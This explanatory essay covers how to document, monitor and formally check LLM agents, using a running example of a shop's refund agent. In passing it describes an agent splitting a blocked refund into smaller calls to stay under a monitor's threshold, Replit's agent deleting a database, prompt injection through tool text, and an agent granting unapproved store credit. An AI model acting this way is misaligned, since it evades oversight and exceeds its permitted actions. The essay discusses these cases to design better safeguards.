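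The shop could give its staff a similar example: "A customer asks for a refund on a $64 kettle 12 days after delivery, and the agent pays it." An employee could try this request and see whether the agent behaves as described. But Wen warns that an example is not a test, and that a well-chosen example can make a skill seem to cover more than it does.

### What practitioners report

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined how much freedom developers give an agent and how they decide that it works well enough, which files cannot show. They surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in depth through interviews, covering 26 domains in all.

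Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Most teams prompted existing models rather than training them further. The researchers conclude that teams choose simple, controllable designs, and that reliability is still their biggest problem.

Short runs make an agent easier to document because it has fewer chances to do something unexpected. Relying on human evaluation, however, can leave part of the intended behaviour undocumented. If an experienced employee reads the refund agent's replies and approves the good ones, her standards are part of the shop's definition of correct behaviour, but they may never be written down. The shop could then lose that part of the definition when she leaves, even if it keeps all its files.

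People whose agents reached production are more likely to answer a survey about production like this one than people whose projects failed, and they may describe their controls more favourably than an auditor would. The figures also date from 2025, and teams may since have allowed longer runs as models improved.

In a study described by Ge and colleagues, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers. The developers regularly revised their instruction files and adjusted the list of actions that an agent must not take, but found it hard to decide how explicitly to state their goals and constraints. The sample is too small to show how common this difficulty is, but none of the repository studies could have revealed it.

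### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed audit of public documentation. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to carry out general tasks with little supervision and without programming by the user, and it needed either substantial public interest or a large or prominent developer. The list has 12 chat products, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

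Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, using websites, manuals, published papers and demonstrations. They did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they could confirm that something did not exist. The companies then had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments for four agents.

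Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluation, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Across 30 agents, that makes 240 entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries without information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
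| Chat products | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |

The last row matters most for a shop that builds its refund agent on such a platform, because the shop would probably have little public evidence about the part it was buying.

The total of 135 is harder to interpret than the more specific counts, because an empty entry under known incidents may only mean that nobody has reported one, which is different from a company not disclosing its own tests. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

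Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies gives the number as two, without explanation. Other companies relied on documents about the underlying model, from which readers can learn little about an agent with its own tools and harness.

Staufer and colleagues used only public information and acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. A company that tests its agent every week but publishes nothing would look the same in the Index as one that never tests. The entries are therefore good evidence of what a customer or regulator could find out, but weak evidence of what the developers knew. The sample also favours large companies and excludes agents built for a single purpose, so its percentages may not hold for smaller products.

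Most agents in the practitioner survey stopped for a person within ten steps, whereas in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found browser agents that gave users little chance to intervene once a task had started. This difference comes at least partly from selection, because the Index included only agents that could make consequential decisions without continuous input. Neither sample shows how independently agents work in general.

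### What researchers study

Developers who want to write down an agent's intended logic can get only limited help from research. Ge and colleagues assigned each of the 355 papers they reviewed to one or more stages of software development.

| Stage | Papers | Share of the 355 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | 215 | 61% |
| Architecture and design | 127 | 36% |
| Implementation and integration | 76 | 21% |
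| Maintenance and evolution | 49 | 14% |
| Requirements | 26 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about a third of the papers belong to several stages. Only 11 papers dealt with requirements alone.

These numbers cover published research, not how developers spend their working time, and developers may discuss requirements at length without anyone writing a paper about it. Ge and colleagues found 1,514 suitable studies but based their main analysis on the 355 with evidence of publication or acceptance. This left out more than a thousand preprints, so the balance among the newest work could be different.

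The imbalance is still a problem because a test needs a standard of correct behaviour. The shop can run its agent on a thousand requests, but it cannot score the two $120 returns until somebody decides what the $200 limit means.

A few of the 26 papers show how researchers obtain such decisions. Ge and colleagues describe one in which Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees about a chatbot planned for a company's human resources department and held a two-day workshop with five AI experts. The employees worried about unreliable answers, so the researchers required the chatbot to cite its sources and to decline to answer when it lacks the information. A similar interview with the shop's support manager could well have revealed how she interpreted the $200 limit. However, Ge and colleagues found little evidence on which interview methods work best, or on how teams settle conflicting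 wishes and keep requirements up to date.

### Why so little is written down

Documentation may be thin because nobody can write an agent's logic down, or because developers could write much more but nobody requires them to. Each explanation fits some omissions better than others.

Developers could easily write much of the missing documentation. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation for 21 of the 30 agents on whether they tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. They also found no documented way to stop four agents that run on their own. Developers can look up these facts in their own code, along with the output fields that Wen had to search for, however unpredictable the model is. A developer who has just changed a prompt also usually knows why, even if her commit message reads only "Tweak prompts".

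Differences between companies also suggest that incentives matter. Claude Code had public information in all eight safety fields, while products from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one. Companies were more likely to document compliance with security and data-protection standards, which business customers often demand, than to publish an AI safety framework. The researchers found no compliance standards for five agents and no safety framework for ten.

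The explanation that the logic cannot be written down is stronger where a document would have to predict behaviour. In three of the seven projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues could test, a deliberate change to a prompt had no effect or an unintended one, so an accurate note of the developer's purpose would have misdescribed the result. Instruction files also grow steadily, which is consistent with developers discovering what they want only as they see an agent work, but this growth shows that they can write a rule down once they have discovered it.

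Some information may be missing because no single organisation has it. The Index describes HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses create their own agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model, so each could document its own part fully and still be unable to describe the finished agent. They would have to share information or test the agent together.

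The studies cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because none compares similar developers with and without pressure to document. A legal duty to document could provide such a comparison, but researchers would need to assess the quality of the new entries as well as their number. HubSpot, for instance, names the firm that tested Breeze for security weaknesses but publishes neither the method nor the results. An index could count that field as filled, although a customer would learn very little from it.

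A duty to document could make the shop record the refund agent's $200 limit, the manager's reading of it and the reason for every change to the prompt. But the shop could not have documented that the agent gave store credit to customers who mentioned a child's birthday until somebody had read the traces and noticed the pattern.

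## Formal rules checked while the agent runs

The refund agent cannot refund more than a customer paid, because code checks every refund call. The shop's developers could check other parts of its policy the same way. A program outside the model can compare each tool call with written rules, before the call runs or afterwards, from the trace. The program follows one run at a time, so it does not need the universal predictions that the undecidability argument rules out.

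A behavioural contract is a set of machine-checkable rules. The idea comes from Design by Contract, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer introduced for ordinary software.

### Which rules a program can check

A precondition must be true before an action. For example, before a refund call, the order must belong to the logged-in customer and the request must fall within 30 days of delivery. An invariant must stay true after every step, and a temporal rule concerns the sequence of events.

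| Part of the shop's policy | Kind of rule | What the program has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds only within 30 days of delivery | Precondition | Delivery date, date of the request |
| No refund beyond what the customer paid | Invariant | Price, total refunded so far |
| Human approval before a refund above $200 | Temporal rule | Refund amount, earlier approvals |
| Store credit "for goodwill gestures" | None yet | Nobody has defined a goodwill gesture |

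In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract contains a class of acceptable outcomes, which may include solving the problem, explaining why the agent cannot decide, or escalating. The contract does not have to prescribe one sequence of steps, so it suits an agent that can succeed by taking steps in different orders. Developers can also keep numerical limits in a separate file with its own version number, so the shop could raise its limit from $200 to $300 without rewriting the contract.

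### Checking the approval rule event by event

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time. Let *large* be true when the agent calls the refund tool for more than $200, and *approved* when an employee approves a refund. The rule "no refund above $200 without earlier approval" becomes

(¬large U approved) ∨ G ¬large,

where ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". Either no large refund occurs until an employee approves one, or no large refund ever occurs. The second half is necessary because "until" alone would require an approval in every run, even one about a $64 kettle.

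*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) checks such rules with a technique called progression. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule as the condition that the rest of the run must meet. If an event is neither a large refund nor an approval, the rule stays the same. An approval turns it into "true", so nothing later can violate it, and a large refund without an earlier approval turns it into "false".

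| Event | Large | Approved | Remaining rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent looks up a $250 order | No | No | Unchanged | Undecided |
| 2. The agent escalates the request to an employee | No | No | Unchanged | Undecided |
| 3. The agent tells the customer to expect a decision | No | No | Unchanged | Undecided |
| 4. The agent calls the refund tool for $250 | Yes | No | False | Violated |
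| 5. The employee approves the refund | No | Yes | False | Violated |

The approval comes one event too late, and the run would satisfy the rule if events 4 and 5 were swapped. A monitor that reads the finished trace can only report the violation, but one placed between the model and the tool could block event 4 before any money moved. A similar block on destructive commands would have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database.

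After one approval, all that remains of this version of the rule is "true", so the agent could refund $900 on a different order without asking anyone. To prevent this, the shop needs a separate copy of the rule for each order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a richer logic whose rules can refer to data such as order numbers. It also examines whether the traces in existing security benchmarks contain enough information to test such rules. The shop's own traces could lack the refund amount, which is needed to tell whether a refund was large, because OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the values passed to a tool.

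Some temporal rules require a later event, such as a confirmation message after every refund. An agent cannot violate this rule mid-run, because it might still send the message. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore reminds the agent of unmet obligations at the end of a session and records a failure if it still does not meet them.

### Two refunds of $125

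Suppose a customer asks for her $250 refund in two parts, and the agent calls the refund tool twice, for $125 each time. Neither call makes *large* true, so the run ends without a violation, even though the customer has received $250 and no employee has seen the case. The monitor applied the rule correctly at every event, but the definition of *large* covers only a single call.

The agent could split a refund without being asked to. If the monitor blocks a $250 call, the rejection is added to the model's context for the next step, and the model might then try smaller amounts.

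The developers can keep the formula and redefine *large* as a call that would bring the total refunded on an order above $200. The first $125 then passes, and the second makes *large* true because the total would be $250. Xiao and colleagues' system supports this kind of rule with counters that track numbers of events and totals during a session. The counters turn each comparison into true or false before the temporal rule uses it. But if the customer asks for the second $125 the next day, in a new session, the counters start from zero, so the shop would have to read the total from its order database.

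Even this doesn't specify what should happen when a customer returns two $150 orders in one week. The support manager thinks of the limit as applying to each order, so both refunds would pass. If she wants to review any customer who gets back more than $200 in total, she needs another rule, and only she can decide which rule the shop intends.

### Monitors compared with model judges

Developers often ask a second language model to read a trace and find violations. They then don't have to write formulas, but the judge has to keep track of events that may be far apart in the trace. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with a system in which a model only labels individual events, for example as "large refund" or "approval", and an LTL monitor applies the rule.

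They tested both methods on records of agents delivering packages, cooking in a text game and carrying out simulated science tasks. Small labelling models combined with the monitor found violations more accurately than the largest models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving some judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, so their difficulty went beyond recognising single events.

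A second experiment used invented sequences of animals, shapes and colours to isolate the problem. The models had to determine whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell close to chance with longer gaps. The leading models handled this simple rule well with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell on rules with many branches.

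The models in this second experiment had no outside tools. A judge that could write and run a short program might do much better, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest studying programs written by models. The first experiment used the output of the LTL monitor with perfect labels as the correct answers. This is reasonable for judging whether a run satisfies a formula, but it doesn't test whether the formula expresses what people wanted.

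The researchers also tried to prevent violations. Their system samples possible continuations of a run, estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps and intervenes if the risk is too high. It can choose the best of five outputs, add a reminder to the prompt or switch to a version of the model that follows only the rules. In every environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations for each model tested, without a significant loss in task performance. The estimate depends on what the model generates, so it gives a weaker assurance than blocking the forbidden call.

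### Blocking a call before it runs

Xiao and colleagues tested blocking on seven kinds of customer service, including banking, hotels and an online market. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had 40 tasks of each kind, some of which the written procedures did not allow.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedures | 91% | 32% | None |
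| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts checked by a program | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the contracts did, but it also blocked most of the permitted ones. When a weaker model ran the agent, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the procedures only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with contracts. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks under every method, so the contracts did not make it more capable.

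These results are strong evidence for checking exact procedures in code, but the benchmark already supplied its procedures as structured conditions. A shop that starts from two English sentences has more work to do and more chances to make a mistake. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a checker that acts earlier, testing temporal rules while the model is still generating a call. Xiao and colleagues point out that this requires control over the model's choice of tokens, which a company using a hosted model may not have.

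*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends contracts to behaviour that may go wrong briefly and then recover. Each contract contains preconditions, invariants, governance policies for actions, and recovery mechanisms. Invariants and policies can be hard or soft. The shop might make the 30-day limit hard and a polite tone soft, so that one curt reply leads to a correction rather than a failed session.

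His measure of success is (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. The contract must hold with probability at least p, deviations must stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent must recover within k steps. He also models gradual drift away from the contract. If drift adds α to the deviation at each step and recovery removes a share γ of it, the two balance at

D* = α/γ.

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, the average deviation settles at 0.2. This is useful only if both rates stay roughly constant.

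Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models from six companies. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed, but this comparison is weak because the agents without contracts had no checker. The results for compliance and recovery are more informative. Compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, and recovery succeeded every time for the leading models but only 17% of the time for the worst. Even when a contract permits recovery, its success therefore depends on the model. Bhardwaj has a patent pending on the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

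### Contracts for tools

The rules above assume that the refund tool still works as it did when the developers wrote the rules. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) checks calls against a versioned contract for each tool. A digital fingerprint links the contract to an approved interface description and changes if anyone edits that description. Ten checks cover details such as the tool's name and version, the caller's permissions, the input format, and whether the call needs confirmation.

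Gupta wrote 45 test cases, of which 35 contained a fault and ten were safe. Running them in four modes with five sets of options produced 900 evaluations. The full set of checks found all 35 faults, blocking 29, requesting a review for three and issuing a warning for three. It flagged none of the safe cases. A check of the input format alone found only eight of the faults.

The 900 evaluations reuse the same 45 cases, so they provide much less evidence than 900 different faults would. The cases also match the kinds of fault the checks are designed to detect, so they show that the program works as designed, but not how often it would catch faults in a live business. None of the cases tested the fingerprint, and turning off that check changed nothing. In a separate test, an edit to the interface file did not affect decisions until the program restarted.

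The harness must also act on the decision. Gupta's program returns an HTTP success code even when the decision is "block", so a harness that checked only the code would go ahead with the call.

Gupta leaves aside tools that change their behaviour while their description stays the same. Suppose the payment provider starts reading the refund amount in cents instead of dollars without changing the field's name or format. The agent requests 64, every check passes, and the customer receives 64 cents. The shop could detect this by comparing the provider's records with the amounts it intended to refund.

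### Guarantees that hold with a probability

In *Position*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose probabilistic contracts for properties that no exact rule can ensure. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that holds with a stated probability when the assumption is true. A plan passes through three layers. The first compares it with the user's wishes and the policy, the second checks whether the agent has been certified for its current situation, and the third supervises the action as it happens. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

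They argue for separate layers because the checks need information that arrives at different times. The shop can reject a plan to refund a stranger before the agent looks anything up, but it can't check the 30-day rule until it has the delivery date. The third layer mainly concerns physical control, as in their care robot example, so the claim that every agent needs all three is less convincing for a refund agent.

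The probability that all three guarantees hold follows from the chain rule:

P(1, 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2).

If each factor is 0.9, the result is about 0.73. If the shop knows only that each guarantee holds in 90% of runs separately, it can be sure only that all three hold together in at least 70% of runs, because the failures might all occur in different runs. Multiplying the separate rates would assume independent failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) avoids this assumption when it combines the reliability of several agents.

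The main weakness is that conditions must stay stable. The shop must estimate the probabilities from earlier runs, and the usual methods assume that runs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Customers who tell each other about store credit violate both assumptions, and a new model or a holiday rush might too. Bensalem and colleagues state that the guarantees do not hold outside the certified conditions, and they list as open problems the effects of drift and how to estimate probabilities from dependent runs. A date check in the refund function still works when customer behaviour changes, as long as the dates are correct.

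### Moving the decision into ordinary code

The shop could also stop asking the model to make the decision. The model would identify the order and the items, and the refund function would do the rest:

```
days  = date of request - delivery date
total = already refunded + price of items
if days > 30:                       refuse
elif total > 200 and not approved:  ask a human
else:                               refund
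```

This restores the precision of the database query. Two customers with the same dates and amounts get the same decision, however they word their requests. A developer can document the decision by copying these lines. The model still interprets the messages and writes the replies, so it could choose the wrong item or describe the result badly.

Moving the decision into code also avoids a problem with blocking. In the healthcare tasks, Xiao and colleagues' contracts reduced the share of permitted tasks completed from 90% to 83%, because the agent did not try again after receiving a block message. If the code makes the decision, the model receives an answer such as "sent to an employee" and does not need to retry.

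Formal rules are less flexible than an agent's judgement. Suppose the database gives 1 March as the delivery date, but the courier left the parcel with a neighbour who was away until 5 March. An agent could read the courier's message and count from the later date, but the function reads only the database field and refuses on day 31. A programmer could add a rule for neighbours, but it wouldn't cover other unusual cases, such as a hospital stay or a damaged label.

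The function could send disputed refusals to an employee. If the shop gets 10,000 late requests a year and one in ten needs five minutes, the employee would spend about 83 hours a year on them. That may be worthwhile for the sake of judgement in unusual cases, though it gives up some of the saving that made the agent attractive.

Anthropic recommends a workflow for well-defined tasks, and comparing a date with a limit is one. Finding out why a kettle leaks may be more open-ended, so the shop could leave that conversation to the model and still put the payment decision in code.

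### What a check without violations establishes

When a monitor reports no violation, the events it observed, as it labelled them, satisfied the rule as written. Alamdari and colleagues' proof that their monitor's verdicts are correct assumes that no label is wrong or missing. A program can reliably apply the label *large* by comparing two numbers. It can also reliably apply *approved* by reading a record that only employees can create, but a model that looks for approval in the conversation might treat a customer's claim that "your manager already agreed" as approval. If the agent can also pay money through a second tool that the monitor doesn't watch, the monitor can miss a violation even when its labels for the first tool are perfect.

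Some harmful behaviour involves no tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that used text from tools to try to redirect an agent. Their general contracts reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, and 82% of the attacks they missed involved no malicious call. Without making a tool call, the refund agent could promise money that the shop does not owe. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

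A monitor also misses violations that no rule covers. When Xiao and colleagues applied their customer-service contracts to 5,435 recorded runs with forbidden actions, the contracts caught 75.1%. Correcting the most influential label raised this only to 75.4%, and the researchers attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts' coverage.

Rules can also be precise without being important. Xiao and colleagues checked 37 rules on another customer-service benchmark, where Claude 3.7 completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its otherwise successful runs broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks cleanly in the benchmark's three areas. The 0% score is correct, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent treated customers properly.

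Alamdari and colleagues warn that a formal rule can fail to capture the social idea behind it, and that choosing what to monitor also means choosing whose interests to protect. Suppose the shop limits store credit to $20 per order and checks the limit in code. The agent gives $20 to customers with late orders who mention a child's birthday and nothing to those who only report a broken kettle. The monitor would report no violation because every credit is within the limit.

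## What a truthful document about an agent can say

The monitor's report that every store credit stayed within the $20 limit would be true, but a customer or regulator could learn very little from it about how the agent decides. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to document the logic of certain AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires them to explain certain automated decisions to the people affected. A company can do both truthfully for an agent if it separates the rules its code enforces from the instructions in its prompt, and both from the behaviour people have measured or seen.

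### The "general logic" in the AI Act

The AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including many of those used in recruitment, credit assessment and education. The refund agent would probably be exempt because the Act's listed areas do not include refund decisions in a shop, but a similar agent that screened job applicants would probably need the documentation.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system already in service on the relevant date generally falls under the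 rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

If the shop has customers in the EU, they must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters".

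If the shop used the SQL query, a developer could describe its general logic by copying the conditions. For the agent, she could describe the loop, the four tools and the two rules in the system prompt, and explain that customers' complaints vary too much for a fixed workflow. All of this would be true, but would describe the agent's intended logic rather than its behaviour. The requirement about parameters is the hardest to meet for an agent. The developer of a simple credit score can state how much weight it gives each fact about a person. The refund agent's developer could list the facts it is supposed to consider, such as the delivery date, but not how much each one counts.

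Other parts of the annex require evidence of behaviour, and these suit an agent well. Providers must record the system's version, any pre-trained models from other companies, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. They must also include test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons", limits on performance and "foreseeable unintended outcomes". The shop could hardly have foreseen the birthday credits from the prompt, but it should include them after the review of the traces.

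Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay within certain financial limits.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires.

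An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score suggested that her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal. The firm argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

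An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that the firm should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the values it had assigned to her and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, but the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

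The words "actually applied" matter for agents because an agent may not follow the procedure the shop intended. The shop could easily send every refused customer a copy of its 30-day rule, but if the agent refused a request on day 12, the rule would not explain the refusal.

The Court's suggestion about different data suits an agent surprisingly well, because the shop can replay the decision with one fact changed. Suppose the agent refuses a $40 refund on day 31. The shop could write to the customer:

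> "An AI agent refused your refund. It had your delivery date, the price of your order and the messages you sent. Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and you wrote on day 31. We repeated the decision 100 times with your details, and the agent refused every time. We then changed only the delivery date, so that you had written on day 30, and it granted the refund 96 times out of 100."

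The customer could use this letter to object that the parcel arrived later than the database shows. A fixed scoring formula gives one result for each set of data, but the agent still refused four times when the request was on time. The shop should therefore report the rates and not promise that an earlier request would have succeeded.

The letter may still leave out part of the procedure. If the shop knows that late customers who mention a child's birthday often get store credit, this is arguably one of the principles its agent actually applies, although nobody intended it. The judgment concerned credit scoring, so we can't be sure how a court would treat such a pattern.

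The right also might not cover refunds. It applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A refused $40 refund may be too minor, although the contract in the Austrian case was worth only €10 a month. The right might still apply if an employee approved whatever the agent recommended, by analogy with a 2023 ruling on credit scores. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it.

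### A one-page document for the refund agent

Developers can also draw on voluntary forms of documentation. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a trained model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Companies later began publishing system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. The shop can refer readers to such a card for facts about the model, but it has to document what it added, including its prompt, its tools and its customers' data.

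The page below sorts statements about the refund agent by what supports them. The results are invented.

> Configuration 14 of the refund agent has been in service since 1 September 2026. It uses the model version of 4 August, with version 9 of the system prompt, version 5 of the tools and version 3 of the harness. We use an agent because customers' complaints vary too much for a fixed workflow.

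| Basis | Statement |
|---|---|
| Enforced by code | The refund function rejects any payment that would bring the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid. This total does not include store credit. |
| Enforced by code | The refund function accepts only orders that belong to the logged-in customer. |
| Instructed | "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery." No code checks the date. |
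| Instructed | "Any refund above $200 needs human approval." We mean the total for an order, but the prompt does not make this clear. |
| Instructed | Store credit is "for goodwill gestures". We have not defined these. |
| Measured | On 14 September we ran the agent once on each of 300 late requests, drawn at random from last year's records, with payments switched off. It attempted no refunds (95% upper limit: 1%). It tried to give store credit without approval in nine runs (3%; 95% interval: 1.4% to 5.6%). None of the order records contained a note. |
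| Measured | On the same day we ran the agent five times on each of 60 other requests. It made the same decision all five times for 51 of them. |
| Seen in use | Late customers who mention a child's birthday often get store credit. We noticed this in traces from configurations 9 to 13 and have not tested the cause. |
| Seen in use | On 20 September the agent refunded $40 on day 31 after reading a note in the order record. In replays of that decision, it attempted the refund in 62 of 100 runs with the note and 9 of 100 without it. |
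| Unknown | How often the agent pays late refunds when an order record contains a note. |
| Unknown | What it does with a $250 request on day 31. Our policy does not settle this case. |
| Unknown | How it responds to customers who deliberately try to manipulate it. |

The late refund on 20 September doesn't contradict the test six days earlier, because the test contained no order with a note. A reader can see this only because the shop recorded what was in its sample. If the shop had written simply that the agent "does not refund late orders", the refund would have made that statement false.

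The observations from use show that something happened, but not how often it will happen again. The replay provides rates, but only for one decision about one customer, so the shop lists the general rate under "Unknown". The "Unknown" part of the list can never be complete, since it contains only the gaps somebody has noticed.

The page also gives separate figures for refunds and store credit. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Their separate safety score is

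1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for the worst kind. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of runs scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. One that commits the worst kind in 2% of runs gets the same score. The shop would treat these agents very differently, so it should report how often each kind of violation occurs as well as any combined score.

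### Rewriting one false sentence

A developer in a hurry might replace the whole page with "The agent refunds only eligible orders." The word "only" makes this a claim about every run, and the late lamp refund has already disproved it. The sentence also leaves the reader to guess what "eligible" means. The shop could replace it with three true sentences:

1. The refund function rejects any payment that would bring the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid.
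2. The system prompt allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires human approval above $200, but no code checks either rule.
3. In 300 test runs on different late requests on 14 September 2026, configuration 14 attempted no refunds, so the rate for requests like these is probably below 1%.

The subject of the false sentence is the agent, and the reader can't tell whether the claim rests on code, a prompt or a test. The subjects of the new sentences are the refund function, the system prompt and a particular configuration in a particular test, so each sentence shows where its evidence comes from. A reader can check the first against the code and the second against the prompt, and can ask for the traces to check the third.

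The three sentences are a weaker promise than the original, which may disappoint the head of customer service. If she needs a stronger one, the developers can change the agent by adding a date check to the refund function. They could then truthfully write: "The refund function pays only if the order database shows a delivery date within the last 30 days." The sentence has to mention the database because the recorded date may be wrong.

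### Turning commitments into instructions

The instructions are the weakest part of the page, since one leaves out what the manager meant and another uses an undefined term. Someone has to write down what the shop's experienced staff would do, because better tests cannot fix these problems.

*Editorial Alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem for institutions where a language model now writes texts that editors would normally review. It proposes a written editorial standard in which editors must recognise their own professional judgement and which engineers must be able to turn into goals for the system. That judgement is largely tacit, meaning that editors apply it reliably but struggle to state it in full. The paper therefore has editors revise the standard when new cases expose a gap.

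The support manager could work the same way. She might struggle to define a goodwill gesture in general, but if the developers showed her the nine test runs in which the agent tried to give credit, she could probably decide each case quickly and explain what made the difference. Her explanations might produce a rule such as "Offer up to $20 when the courier caused the delay, and do not consider the customer's family circumstances." An outsider can inspect this rule and disagree with it, which is hardly possible with the phrase "for goodwill gestures".

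Some software developers already write ethical commitments into the files that their coding agents read. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) points out that most responsible-AI frameworks are written for human developers, whereas these files instruct the agent directly. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) searched 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 open-source projects for such commitments. Most of those it found were about people close to the agent, such as its developers and the project's maintainers. That may be reasonable for a coding agent, but a shop that followed the same pattern would leave out its customers, whom its agent affects most.

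A clear instruction may still be impossible to test. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), which compares instruction files with the code that agents then write, leaves out instructions for which no observable measure could be built. The shop could apply the same test to its page. It can measure compliance with the 30-day rule from dates and payments, and with the new credit rule from the amount and the reason for the delay. But it could not meaningfully measure compliance with "Treat customers fairly" until it had decided what to count.

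The shop also needs to record on whose authority the agent acted. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) argues that neither a prompt with a set of tools nor a log of tool calls shows what an agent was doing in terms its users would recognise. For example, a log may not show whether an agent sent an email because the user approved it or because the agent inferred that the user wanted it. To fix this, the paper proposes a "code of conduct" that ties actions to conditions. In one example, a research agent may commit a change to its code only if it has linked the change to a hypothesis formed in advance.

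Similarly, the store-credit tool could block any credit that has neither an employee's approval nor a reason from the manager's list. The shop could then add to its page the enforced statement that every credit has a recorded approval or a listed reason. The model would still choose the reason, though, so the statement wouldn't guarantee that the reason was true.

### Diagrams that leave out the exchanges

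Annex IV also requires a description of the system's architecture, including how its components feed into each other. Developers usually draw this as a diagram. *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (Rausch and Wittek, 2026) adapts a common method for drawing a system at four levels of detail, from its surroundings down to its code. The paper applies the adapted method to three industrial systems: a test-script generator, a tool that reconstructs the architecture of robotics software, and a resale-price estimator.

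The second-level diagrams show the running parts and the connections between them. Each connection is labelled with its protocol, such as HTTP or MCP, but not with the documents or data sent over it. That information reappears only in the more detailed diagrams.

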